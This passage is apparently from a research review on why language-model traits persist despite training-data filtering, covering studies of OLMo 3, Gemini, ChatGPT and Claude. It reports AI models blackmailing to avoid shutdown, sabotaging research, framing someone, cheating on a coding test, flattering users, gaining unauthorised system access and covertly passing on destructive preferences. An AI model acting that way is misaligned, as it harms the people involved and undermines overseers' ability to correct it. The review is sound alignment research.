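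Rosser and Lee repeated parts of the study with a version of OLMo 3 from before midtraining, to reduce that stage's role. This model gave usable assistant answers only 0.6% of the time, and opening with "Okay" did not help. After four times as much SFT as before, it behaved coherently and showed mostly the same habits.

The researchers tested deletion again for two of the habits, presenting both sides and validating feelings. It worked somewhat better than it had after midtraining, especially when they deleted the top 10% of the data for validating feelings. Training on a narrow subject also reproduced less of the full model's behaviour than before. Both changes suggest that midtraining was partly why deletion had failed.

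That was only part of the reason, since deletion still worked less well than the researchers had expected. Pretraining may already give the model part of an assistant character, as Hewitt and colleagues' results with the early OLMo suggest, or the habits may be spread throughout the SFT data. Some of the improvement may not be real, because models that scored lower on a habit often also gave fewer usable answers.

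A more direct test would repeat the deletions on a model midtrained without instructions or written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues have already midtrained such a version of OLMo 3 to see how this affects its general ability, and its average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8. Repeating the deletions on that model would show how much of the effect comes from the assistant-like text and how much from midtraining's extra mathematics and code.

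### What the study can say about harmful behaviour

The small training run is the main reason for caution. Rosser and Lee's SFT model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. A full SFT run has about 90 times as many examples and might teach habits that the short run could only bring out. The adapter may also limit what the model can learn, though it was evidently large enough for the model to learn refusal.

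Most of the habits, such as using bold text, are harmless, and some are useful. The study did not test threats, insults or sabotage. A harmful behaviour could be as easy to remove as refusal if it has a distinct source, or as persistent as the habit of presenting both sides if it belongs to a character the model has already learned. Google DeepMind also found that SFT filtering had surprisingly little effect in Gemini, including on blackmail in a contrived test, so the problem isn't limited to harmless habits or small training runs.

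The study provides no evidence about filtering pretraining data. Readers objected that its title, which refers to data filtering in general, could mislead people about this, and Rosser and Lee agreed that their work isn't relevant to pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' models could not state biological facts that had been missing from all their training data. OLMo 3, by contrast, had already seen trillions of tokens, and over a million assistant conversations, before the researchers deleted anything.

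Before attempting attribution and retraining, a developer can run a version of this test that needs less compute, by starting the earlier model's answer in the right style and checking whether the behaviour already appears. If it does, deleting examples from the later stage will probably achieve little. The developer could instead change the earlier data or use post-training to teach a different response. If the behaviour appears only after SFT, as refusal did, searching the SFT data is more likely to be worthwhile.

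## Gemini and ChatGPT: traits passed on through model-written training data

Google's chatbot Gemini seems to have most of its safety-related behaviour by the end of SFT, but filtering the SFT data to remove bad behaviour often worked poorly, as it did in the OLMo 3 removal study. Google DeepMind investigated why and traced two of Gemini's traits largely to the model that had written the training answers. OpenAI has described a similar process behind ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

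### Gemini after SFT alone

Google DeepMind applied only Gemini's normal SFT to the pretrained Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash models, then compared them with the public versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model had very similar scores on the safety tests.

The tests covered different behaviours. Some presented a dilemma and recorded whether the model made the wrong choice. Others counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful. In a programming test, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a script it couldn't edit, and a judge checked whether it cheated. The team also ran the models on 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, but many of the problems the judges flagged there were probably false alarms.

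One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence about other companies. The same reader thought the tests might miss whatever reinforcement learning does change. Another asked how much SFT adds to pretraining, which the comparison can't show because every model in it had been through both.

Reinforcement learning could also affect a model indirectly. Language models write many of the answers in SFT data, and those models may have gone through reinforcement learning themselves. Google DeepMind notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher model has it, for example from reinforcement learning. So the result shows that a Gemini model's own reinforcement learning changes these scores very little, but an earlier model's could still affect them.

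### Three traits and seven explanations

For the follow-up study, the team chose three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone and that other models mostly lack:

- **Negative emotion:** The researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and a judge rated the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Disbelief about the date:** They asked for summaries of documents dated 2026, using 800 prompts, and counted how often the model doubted that it was really 2026.
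- **Blackmail:** They used a contrived test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, and counted how often it did so. Anthropic blames pretraining text about AI for the same behaviour in Claude.

They considered seven explanations for why such traits survive filtering. Two of them assume that a model in training settles on an assistant character that fits all the data it has seen. The last column shows what each explanation predicts if the prompts stay the same but a model without the trait writes the answers.

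| Explanation | How the trait survives filtering | Would the new answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Answers that show the trait too faintly for a filter to notice add up to a stronger form | Yes |
| Subliminal learning | Answers carry the trait even though their content has nothing to do with it | Yes |
| Character from pretraining | Pretraining taught the model what "Gemini" is like, and the SFT answers tell it that it is Gemini | Yes |
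| Character inferred during SFT | The remaining answers still suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait | Yes |
| Gap in the prompts | No SFT prompt covers the situation, so the model falls back on the pretraining prior | No |
| Misleading prompts | The choice of prompts pushes the model towards the trait, however good the answers are | No |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait | No |

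### The same prompts with different teachers

To compare these predictions, the researchers used a second set of SFT data, OLMo 3's, which did not produce the traits. They drew 10,000 random prompts from it and made four training sets. One kept the original answers, which came from the Chinese models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three had new answers, one set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

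Flash still doubted the date and blackmailed after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on the original OLMo answers. In the Kimi and GLM runs, too, students generally scored higher on these two traits when their teachers did. The starting model and the prompts were the same each time, so the difference must come from the answers.

The students doubted the date less often than their teachers did, but blackmailed more often. Google DeepMind takes this as a sign that some traits pass to the student more easily than others on these prompts.

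Training on OLMo 3's answers seems to have made Flash less willing to blackmail, not just less likely to notice the opportunity. OLMo 3 itself almost never recognises the opportunity, probably because it isn't capable enough, and training on its data might have made Flash miss it too. But this version of Flash recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than the other trained versions, and when it did, it was less likely than any of them to go through with the blackmail.

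Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's SFT prompts to OLMo's, whichever teacher wrote the answers. The cause may be a gap in Gemini's prompts, frustrated answers that only those prompts produce, or both. Pretraining also seems to play a part, because OLMo showed significantly less negative emotion than Gemini when both were trained on the OLMo data. The team did not investigate this trait further.

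### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The researchers next looked for the particular answers that pass on blackmail and disbelief about the date. They began by mixing Gemini's and OLMo's answers at random. Disbelief about the date rose smoothly with the share of answers from Gemini. The results for blackmail were noisier, and it seemed to need fewer Gemini answers.

They then guessed which prompts might matter. For the date, they chose the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date, about 7% of the total. For blackmail, they chose the 540 where either answer involved role-play, about 5%. In each case, they trained Flash on four versions of the data:

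| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Did Flash show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Yes |
| Deleted | OLMo's answers | No |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Replacing Gemini's answers to these few prompts removed the trait, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The first row shows that Gemini's answers to those prompts can produce the disbelief even when another model wrote all the other answers. A developer who had only tried deletion would have wrongly concluded that answers about dates do not contribute to it.

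The two results are compatible because replacement does two things at once. Let D be the dataset with Gemini's answers throughout, S the date prompts with those answers, and S′ the same prompts with OLMo's answers. If B is again how often the trained model shows the trait, the reduction from replacing S with S′ is:

B(D) − B(D with S′ instead of S) = [B(D) − B(D without S)] + [B(D without S) − B(D with S′ instead of S)]

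The first bracket, the effect of deleting Gemini's answers, was close to zero, so almost all of the reduction must come from the second, the effect of adding OLMo's answers. OLMo's answers presumably show an assistant that treats dates normally, and this outweighs whatever the model learns from the other 9,266 Gemini answers. This is probably also why rewriting worked better than deletion for Luo and colleagues.

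This gives developers a reason to replace suspect answers where possible instead of deleting them. Google DeepMind calls these prompt sets both sufficient and necessary, but they are necessary only in a limited sense. In the deletion runs, the trait still appears without them as long as Gemini wrote everything else.

The team tried three more sets of prompts: 210 that either model refused, 89 refusals from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and 2,327 where either answer mentioned that the conversation might be a simulation. None affected disbelief about the date more than a random set of the same size would have. Almost all affected blackmail, especially when the researchers added a few Gemini answers to OLMo data. Even the 89 WildGuardMix refusals, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

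Google DeepMind thinks that Gemini blackmails because it tends to treat the test as role-play, and that training on its role-play answers passes on this tendency. That seems reasonable for a contrived scenario, but it doesn't explain why training on refusals also increased blackmail. Many kinds of Gemini answers may contribute, or some of these differences may be noise. The date result is easier to believe, because only the set with an obvious connection to dates had an unusual effect.

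### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Subliminal learning is the strangest of the seven explanations, and it would be the hardest for a filter to deal with. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model a trait, for example with an instruction that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
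2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student names owls much more often than before. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists for each animal. When the teacher's preference came from an instruction, their Llama 3.1 8B students named the teacher's animal almost every time. No toxicity classifier or human reader would find anything to remove from such data.

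Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simple calculation shows why this would help. Suppose the student has parameters θ₀, and the teacher has parameters θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that gave it the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J holds the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, with step size η, the student's first step is:

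s = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is:

s · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, yet the traits passed from one to the other. Google DeepMind therefore counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning.

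That argument has since weakened. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many pairs of small models on number lists and found some transfer even when the teacher and student did not share starting weights, training data or architecture. They count a run as successful if the student favours the teacher's animal more than every control student does. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, 97% of runs succeeded when teacher and student came from the same model. 19% succeeded when the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, far more than chance would produce.

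Transfer between different models was usually much weaker. Among the successful Pythia runs, the median increase in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points for the same model and 0.8 points when the weights and data order both differed. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Tang and colleagues used small pretrained models and tested mostly animal preferences, so it isn't clear how far these results apply to Gemini.

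They also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, and because the student writes the text, it contains nothing from the teacher to filter. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Flash learned from finished answers, so the weaker results with number lists are the closer comparison.

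It is still unclear how numbers carry a preference. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of the model that served as both teacher and student, and transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This suggests the signal depends on accidental connections inside the model, which two different models would be unlikely to share. But Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal can be much simpler. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began a list with each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A different model could plausibly learn from such frequencies, although the researchers didn't show that this explains transfer between models.

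Students don't always acquire the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop a similar preference instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that keeps naming owls may have acquired only the concept of owls, not the teacher's liking for them. A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a student therefore can't assume that the teacher has exactly the same one.

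The effect also occurs with behaviour that could do real damage. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students acquired a teacher's preference for destructive actions from 1,200 records of agent work that a keyword filter had cleaned. The researchers then had a language model check the records again. It had caught all five destructive test cases written without the filtered keywords, but it removed only one record. There is no sign that this second filter helped, as average transfer was 35.5% before it and 41.8% after. The increase is probably noise, since removing that one record moved a single student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

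If the data look harmless, inspecting the trained model may be more useful. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the acquired trait from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights, without access to the training data. This method can reveal which trait the student acquired, but not which examples caused it.

### What the Gemini experiments leave unexplained

Other teachers' answers removed blackmail and disbelief about the date, so pretraining had not fixed these traits permanently. The traits also appeared with OLMo's prompts, so Gemini's own SFT prompts aren't needed to produce them. Google DeepMind considers a simple explanation based on a pretrained "Gemini" character unlikely, because a single character should have made all three traits rise and fall together.

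Subliminal learning is unlikely to be the main cause. It can occur even when the training text is unrelated to the trait, whereas Gemini's answers about dates had far more effect on disbelief about the date than its other answers did. However, it could contribute to the disbelief that remains after the prompts about dates are removed. Tang and colleagues' results mean that different starting weights no longer rule this out.

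Two explanations remain: the filter misses mild examples, or the model infers a character from the teacher's answers as a whole. The smooth rise with Gemini's share of the answers fits both. Google DeepMind sees it as mild evidence for the character explanation and says it still doesn't know which data pass the traits on after filtering. A useful test would be to train Flash only on Gemini's answers to mathematics and coding problems. If Flash's answers still expressed doubt about the date, mild examples of the same doubt would be an unlikely cause, although subliminal learning would remain possible.

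The researchers did not replace answers in Gemini's own SFT data, so it's unknown whether doing so would remove these traits from the public chatbot. A developer would also have to choose the right prompts. Prompts about dates were an obvious choice for disbelief about the date, but role-play prompts were a much less obvious choice for blackmail. The developer would need to check the replacement teacher too, since it can pass on its own habits.

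SFT still looks like a good place to act on these two traits, if the developer changes what the model imitates and doesn't just delete examples. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists both Gemini studies as part of an effort to improve the production models. It also describes fine-tuning models with synthetic documents that teach positive traits, which is another way to add good examples.

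### ChatGPT's goblins

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins is much less serious than blackmail, but its source is better documented. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors with GPT-5.1, in November 2025. Users had complained that the new model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

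This did not seem alarming until the creatures became more common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI then found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The other third came from conversations without Nerdy.

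OpenAI next looked at answers produced during reinforcement learning, comparing those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same tasks that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. This kind of comparison is a good way to find such a fault, because the task's difficulty or subject can't explain the difference in reward.

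The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training continued, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The ratio between the two rates therefore stayed about the same, so Nerdy answers could still mention goblins far more often even as mentions increased in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI thinks later training then reinforced the habit because the model's answers mentioned creatures more often, some of those answers became SFT data, and training on them made such mentions even more likely. In the SFT data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and unusually many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

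The evidence for the faulty reward is strong. The role of the SFT data is plausible but less certain, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without those examples. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did after Nerdy's retirement. This is consistent with the SFT data passing on the habit. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have learned from the faulty reward as well.

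### Why a rewarded habit spreads

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried to explain why a habit learned under one set of instructions sometimes appears under others. They fine-tuned small models to mention goblins, using a different system prompt each time, and then tested each model under all the prompts. They measured how narrowly the habit had generalised:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

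They also compared the models' internal activations before this training. A habit spread more widely if the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default assistant character. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, the correlation between distance from the default and how narrowly the habit spread was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the goblin habit spread widely when taught under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", but stayed mostly confined to the training prompt when taught under some other prompts.

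A playful prompt alone kept goblins fairly contained, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. When the researchers first trained the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would by default, narrowness fell to 51.3 points. This preliminary training reduced narrowness much more for flattery, from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

Earlier training mattered even more. If a model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, the effect of further goblin training under other prompts spread almost completely, and average narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. This makes OpenAI's feedback loop more plausible. Once goblin-filled answers enter general SFT data, later training of a playful personality may affect the whole chatbot. But Zhao and colleagues trained the models to mention goblins in every answer, which is a much stronger signal than a slightly biased reward.

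They also propose a remedy that doesn't require finding the responsible data. During training, they penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour under a reference prompt. In a reinforcement learning experiment, this cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A company that wants several personalities could use a similar penalty to keep their habits separate.

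### The fixes and later models

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5, which was already in training, it relied on an instruction in its coding tool, Codex. The instruction forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. This can hide the habit in Codex without removing it from the model.

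Goblins are unusually easy to filter, because a simple word search finds nearly all of them. The bigger problem is that such searches also catch legitimate uses. OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and the same must be true of many uses of "pigeon". Filtering may also leave the habit in place. In the Gemini results, disbelief about the date survived the deletion of every prompt where an answer mentioned a date, and playful answers without any creatures might likewise be enough to preserve the goblin habit. Removing the reward was the more important fix, because the reward would otherwise have kept producing new examples.

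There is little evidence about whether these fixes worked in later models. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research and user reports up to 1 October 2026, when GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were OpenAI's current models, and found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest releases. Small informal tests can easily miss a rare habit. In *goblin mode 24 hours later*, GPT-5.5 did not mention goblins in any of ten answers to an open question about fantasy and adventure, with or without the Codex instruction, although OpenAI's own figures show that it had the habit. A useful check would need counts from large numbers of ordinary conversations, like those OpenAI published for its earlier models.

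### GPT-4o's flattery

A faulty reward can also make a chatbot harmful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT so eager to please that it encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and standard tests and a small user trial also gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block the launch. It changed the system prompt within days and then restored the previous version of the model. The rollback confirms that the update was at fault but can't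 show which change mattered most, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. If that explanation is right, filtering harmful text out of the training data would not have prevented the problem.

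## Claude: blackmail in tests and pretraining text about AI

OpenAI traced GPT-4o's flattery to a change in rewards. When Claude models blackmailed people in tests, Anthropic considered whether rewards were also at fault, but concluded that the behaviour came mainly from pretraining and that safety training had failed to correct it. The evidence for a gap in safety training is fairly good, but there is much less evidence about which pretraining text was responsible.

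### The blackmail test

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the test scenario. Claude monitors email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle Johnson plans to shut it down. Claude finds evidence in the inbox that Johnson is having an affair, which it can threaten to reveal unless he cancels the shutdown. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

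The 96% rate is partly a result of the test's design. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told a journalist that the exercise was meant to produce results visceral enough to make the risk real to policymakers. The rate is therefore not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

Anthropic also used two related tests, in which the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across all three tests.

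### Three possible causes

Anthropic considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding this behaviour.
- Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as training for technical ability.
- Safety training didn't cover this kind of situation, so Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

The company now thinks the third is largely responsible. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety data was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that mostly answered questions, but in the blackmail test Claude has an email account and acts without a user to talk to.

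To check this, Anthropic put a smaller Claude model through a shortened version of its post-training that focused on safety data. Misconduct in the tests fell only slightly and soon levelled off, as one would expect if the data didn't cover such situations. The result also counts against the first explanation, because a reward that encouraged blackmail should have made misconduct more common.

In another experiment, the researchers took safety conversations from reinforcement learning and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. With these conversations in the training mix, scores on the three tests still improved slightly faster. Safety training evidently carries over better when it looks a little more like the situation where it is needed.

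The second explanation is harder to dismiss. Anthropic argues against it partly because misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation. But that reinforcement learning used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it can't show the effect of large amounts of training on coding or other technical work. A better test would add that training and measure whether blackmail increased.

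### Evidence for the pretraining prior

If safety training mainly taught the model how a character called Claude behaves, the model should misbehave more when the AI in the story has another name. Anthropic checked this with Claude Sonnet 4 by giving the AI in the research-sabotage test randomly chosen names. The model misbehaved much more often under those names, although the rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude.

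This fits the explanation, but an unfamiliar name could also make the scenario look more like fiction. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini blackmails partly because it treats the test as role-play. The name experiment also doesn't show where the model learned how the other characters should behave.

Anthropic next tried to change the prior directly. It further trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to think and act. None of the stories was written with blackmail or the other tests in mind. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on general chats and compared it with a model fine-tuned on the same chats but not trained on the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

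In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect from documents that discuss a model's intended behaviour. Two models with identical safety fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. The documents also substantially reduced misconduct in blackmail-style tests.

The improvements from such documents also lasted. Anthropic made four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the constitution, and put all four through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout.

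These experiments show that text resembling pretraining data can change how a model acts in the tests. They don't identify the text that taught Claude to blackmail, because Anthropic never retrained the model with any of its pretraining text removed. The company considers science fiction the most likely source, but this is an inference, and The Next Web states it too firmly in its headline. Stories about a well-behaved AI might help even if Claude had learned about blackmail from crime novels or news reports. Science fiction is still a plausible source, because a scene with the computer Hal ranked highest in Anthropic's 2023 shutdown example.

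The models Anthropic tested had finished pretraining before it published the blackmail study, so they couldn't have learned the plot from reports about the study. Later Claude models may have been trained on a great deal of text about it.

### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

The most obvious remedy was to train Claude on good behaviour in similar situations. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Claude responded to them, and a language model filtered out every response in which Claude took the unethical option. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of the remaining conversations reduced the average misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Filtering instead with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's reinforcement learning worked even less well.

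The researchers then produced new answers by giving Claude an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, which they deleted before training. They again kept only answers in which Claude behaved well, but these answers more often explained the ethical reasons. With the best instruction, misconduct fell to about 3%. The pattern was similar when every dataset had 8,000 conversations, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

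| Fine-tuning data | Approximate size | Average misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons | 29 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasons and more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row is the most surprising, because 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In one of these conversations, a security specialist at a power company asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more of the grid without human approval. Claude declines to choose a limit, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up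 their decisions. The conversation includes no threat to an AI and no opportunity for blackmail.

This result depended on the subject matter and on a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice it had drafted to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no advice data. Skipping a different step, in which Claude improved the users' questions, raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. A filter for harmful text would probably not have distinguished the drafts from the final rewrites, because it would have accepted both.

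Anthropic also expanded its document training with synthetic blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and with stories in which an AI stays calm under criticism or sets sensible boundaries. Training on a large set of these reduced misconduct in the blackmail test from 65% to 19%. This result covers only blackmail, so it can't be compared directly with the table. In a related experiment, the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens of documents, so more documents may reduce it below 19%.

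Documents taught models the contents of the constitution better than chats with the same information did. Anthropic thinks this is because models acquire most of their knowledge from documents in pretraining, while chats mainly teach them how to use it. But the models had not fully adopted the character in those documents. They answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what they themselves believe, and this difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also doesn't know which part of the stories helped. The emphasis on psychological health may matter, or any stories about a kind and ethical AI might be enough.

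### Near-copies of the test

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test, but Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet in situations unlike its training data it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Training on near-copies of a test can hide a problem because the test covers only a few of the situations where the problem occurs. Suppose a model would misbehave in 200 kinds of situation, and the developer tests three of them. Training that corrects only those three brings the misbehaviour score to zero but leaves the other 197 uncorrected, and the developer can no longer detect the problem with the test.

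In Anthropic's experiments, training on near-copies of the three tests lowered misconduct in those tests but not in a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour among those Anthropic compared on an older version of that assessment. A good score after training on advice is also better evidence of a general improvement, because the advice looks so different from the tests.

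However, in December, seven months after the blackmail results, Lindsey (2026) warned that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models.

Claude models have also caused trouble outside fictional tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic had turned off some safeguards for these evaluations. It blames poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow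 task. Models can reason and act this way without a threat of shutdown, so a perfect score in the blackmail test would not have ruled out either fault.

### Retraining without text about AI

Anthropic's account doesn't include an experiment that removes text about AI and retrains from scratch. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

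The researchers filtered the documents with a blocklist. Some terms were enough to remove a document by themselves, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "large language models". The list removed other documents only if they mentioned an intelligent machine or similar entity and also contained a negative word, such as "robot" together with "kills". The researchers adjusted the list until it caught all 230 relevant documents in a hand-labelled sample while removing less than a tenth of the corpus. It removed 9.3% of pretraining documents and 7.9% of midtraining documents. They replaced these with repeats of the remaining documents, so the filtered model didn't train on less data.

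Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their data. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving badly. Both sets also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The team tested the models on thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same scenarios. Claude wrote another 1,503 from a textbook, and the researchers did not use these to generate the documents.

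The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, every model had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, based on OLMo 3's data, and a system prompt calling it a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Article questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
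| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered, plus good AI behaviour | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered, plus good AI behaviour | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad AI behaviour | 51% | 40% | 21% |

Filtering clearly changed the answers, which is the most direct evidence that ordinary text about AI can make a model's choices worse. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, and filtering as well helped only a little more.

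Post-training reduced the benefit of filtering from 14 percentage points to six, but the model with good examples stayed 25 points ahead of the unfiltered model. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of Python and multiple-choice questions didn't bring the misaligned choices back. But the good examples didn't protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice, whatever their pretraining data.

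### Bad examples that seemed to help

In the last row of the table, extra documents about misbehaving AI made the model slightly worse before post-training. Oddly, after post-training it chose the misaligned answer 21% of the time, less often than either the unfiltered model (34%) or the filtered model.

Tice and colleagues suggest that including more bad behaviour early in training makes it easier for post-training to correct, just as 4chan data made OLMo-1B easier to detoxify. The effect of timing complicates this explanation. The rate after post-training was 42% when the team added bad examples only during midtraining and 43% when it added them in a short extra stage after midtraining, both well above the unfiltered model's 34%.

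The early and late versions differ in the number of bad examples as well as their timing, since the model that saw them throughout saw about 11 times as many. It may have needed that much exposure to form a clear representation of misbehaviour, or enough ordinary text afterwards to separate the behaviour from its representation of an assistant. Neither explanation has been tested. The model's rate also fell sharply early in midtraining, while it was still seeing bad examples, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They trained only one model for each condition, so they can't tell how much of the result is due to chance. The result is not enough reason for a developer to add stories about treacherous AI to training data.

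### Weaknesses in the filtering result

In a test with two options, a model that guesses scores 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may only reflect near-random guessing about which answer an AI would choose. It is not evidence of a strong preference for misconduct.

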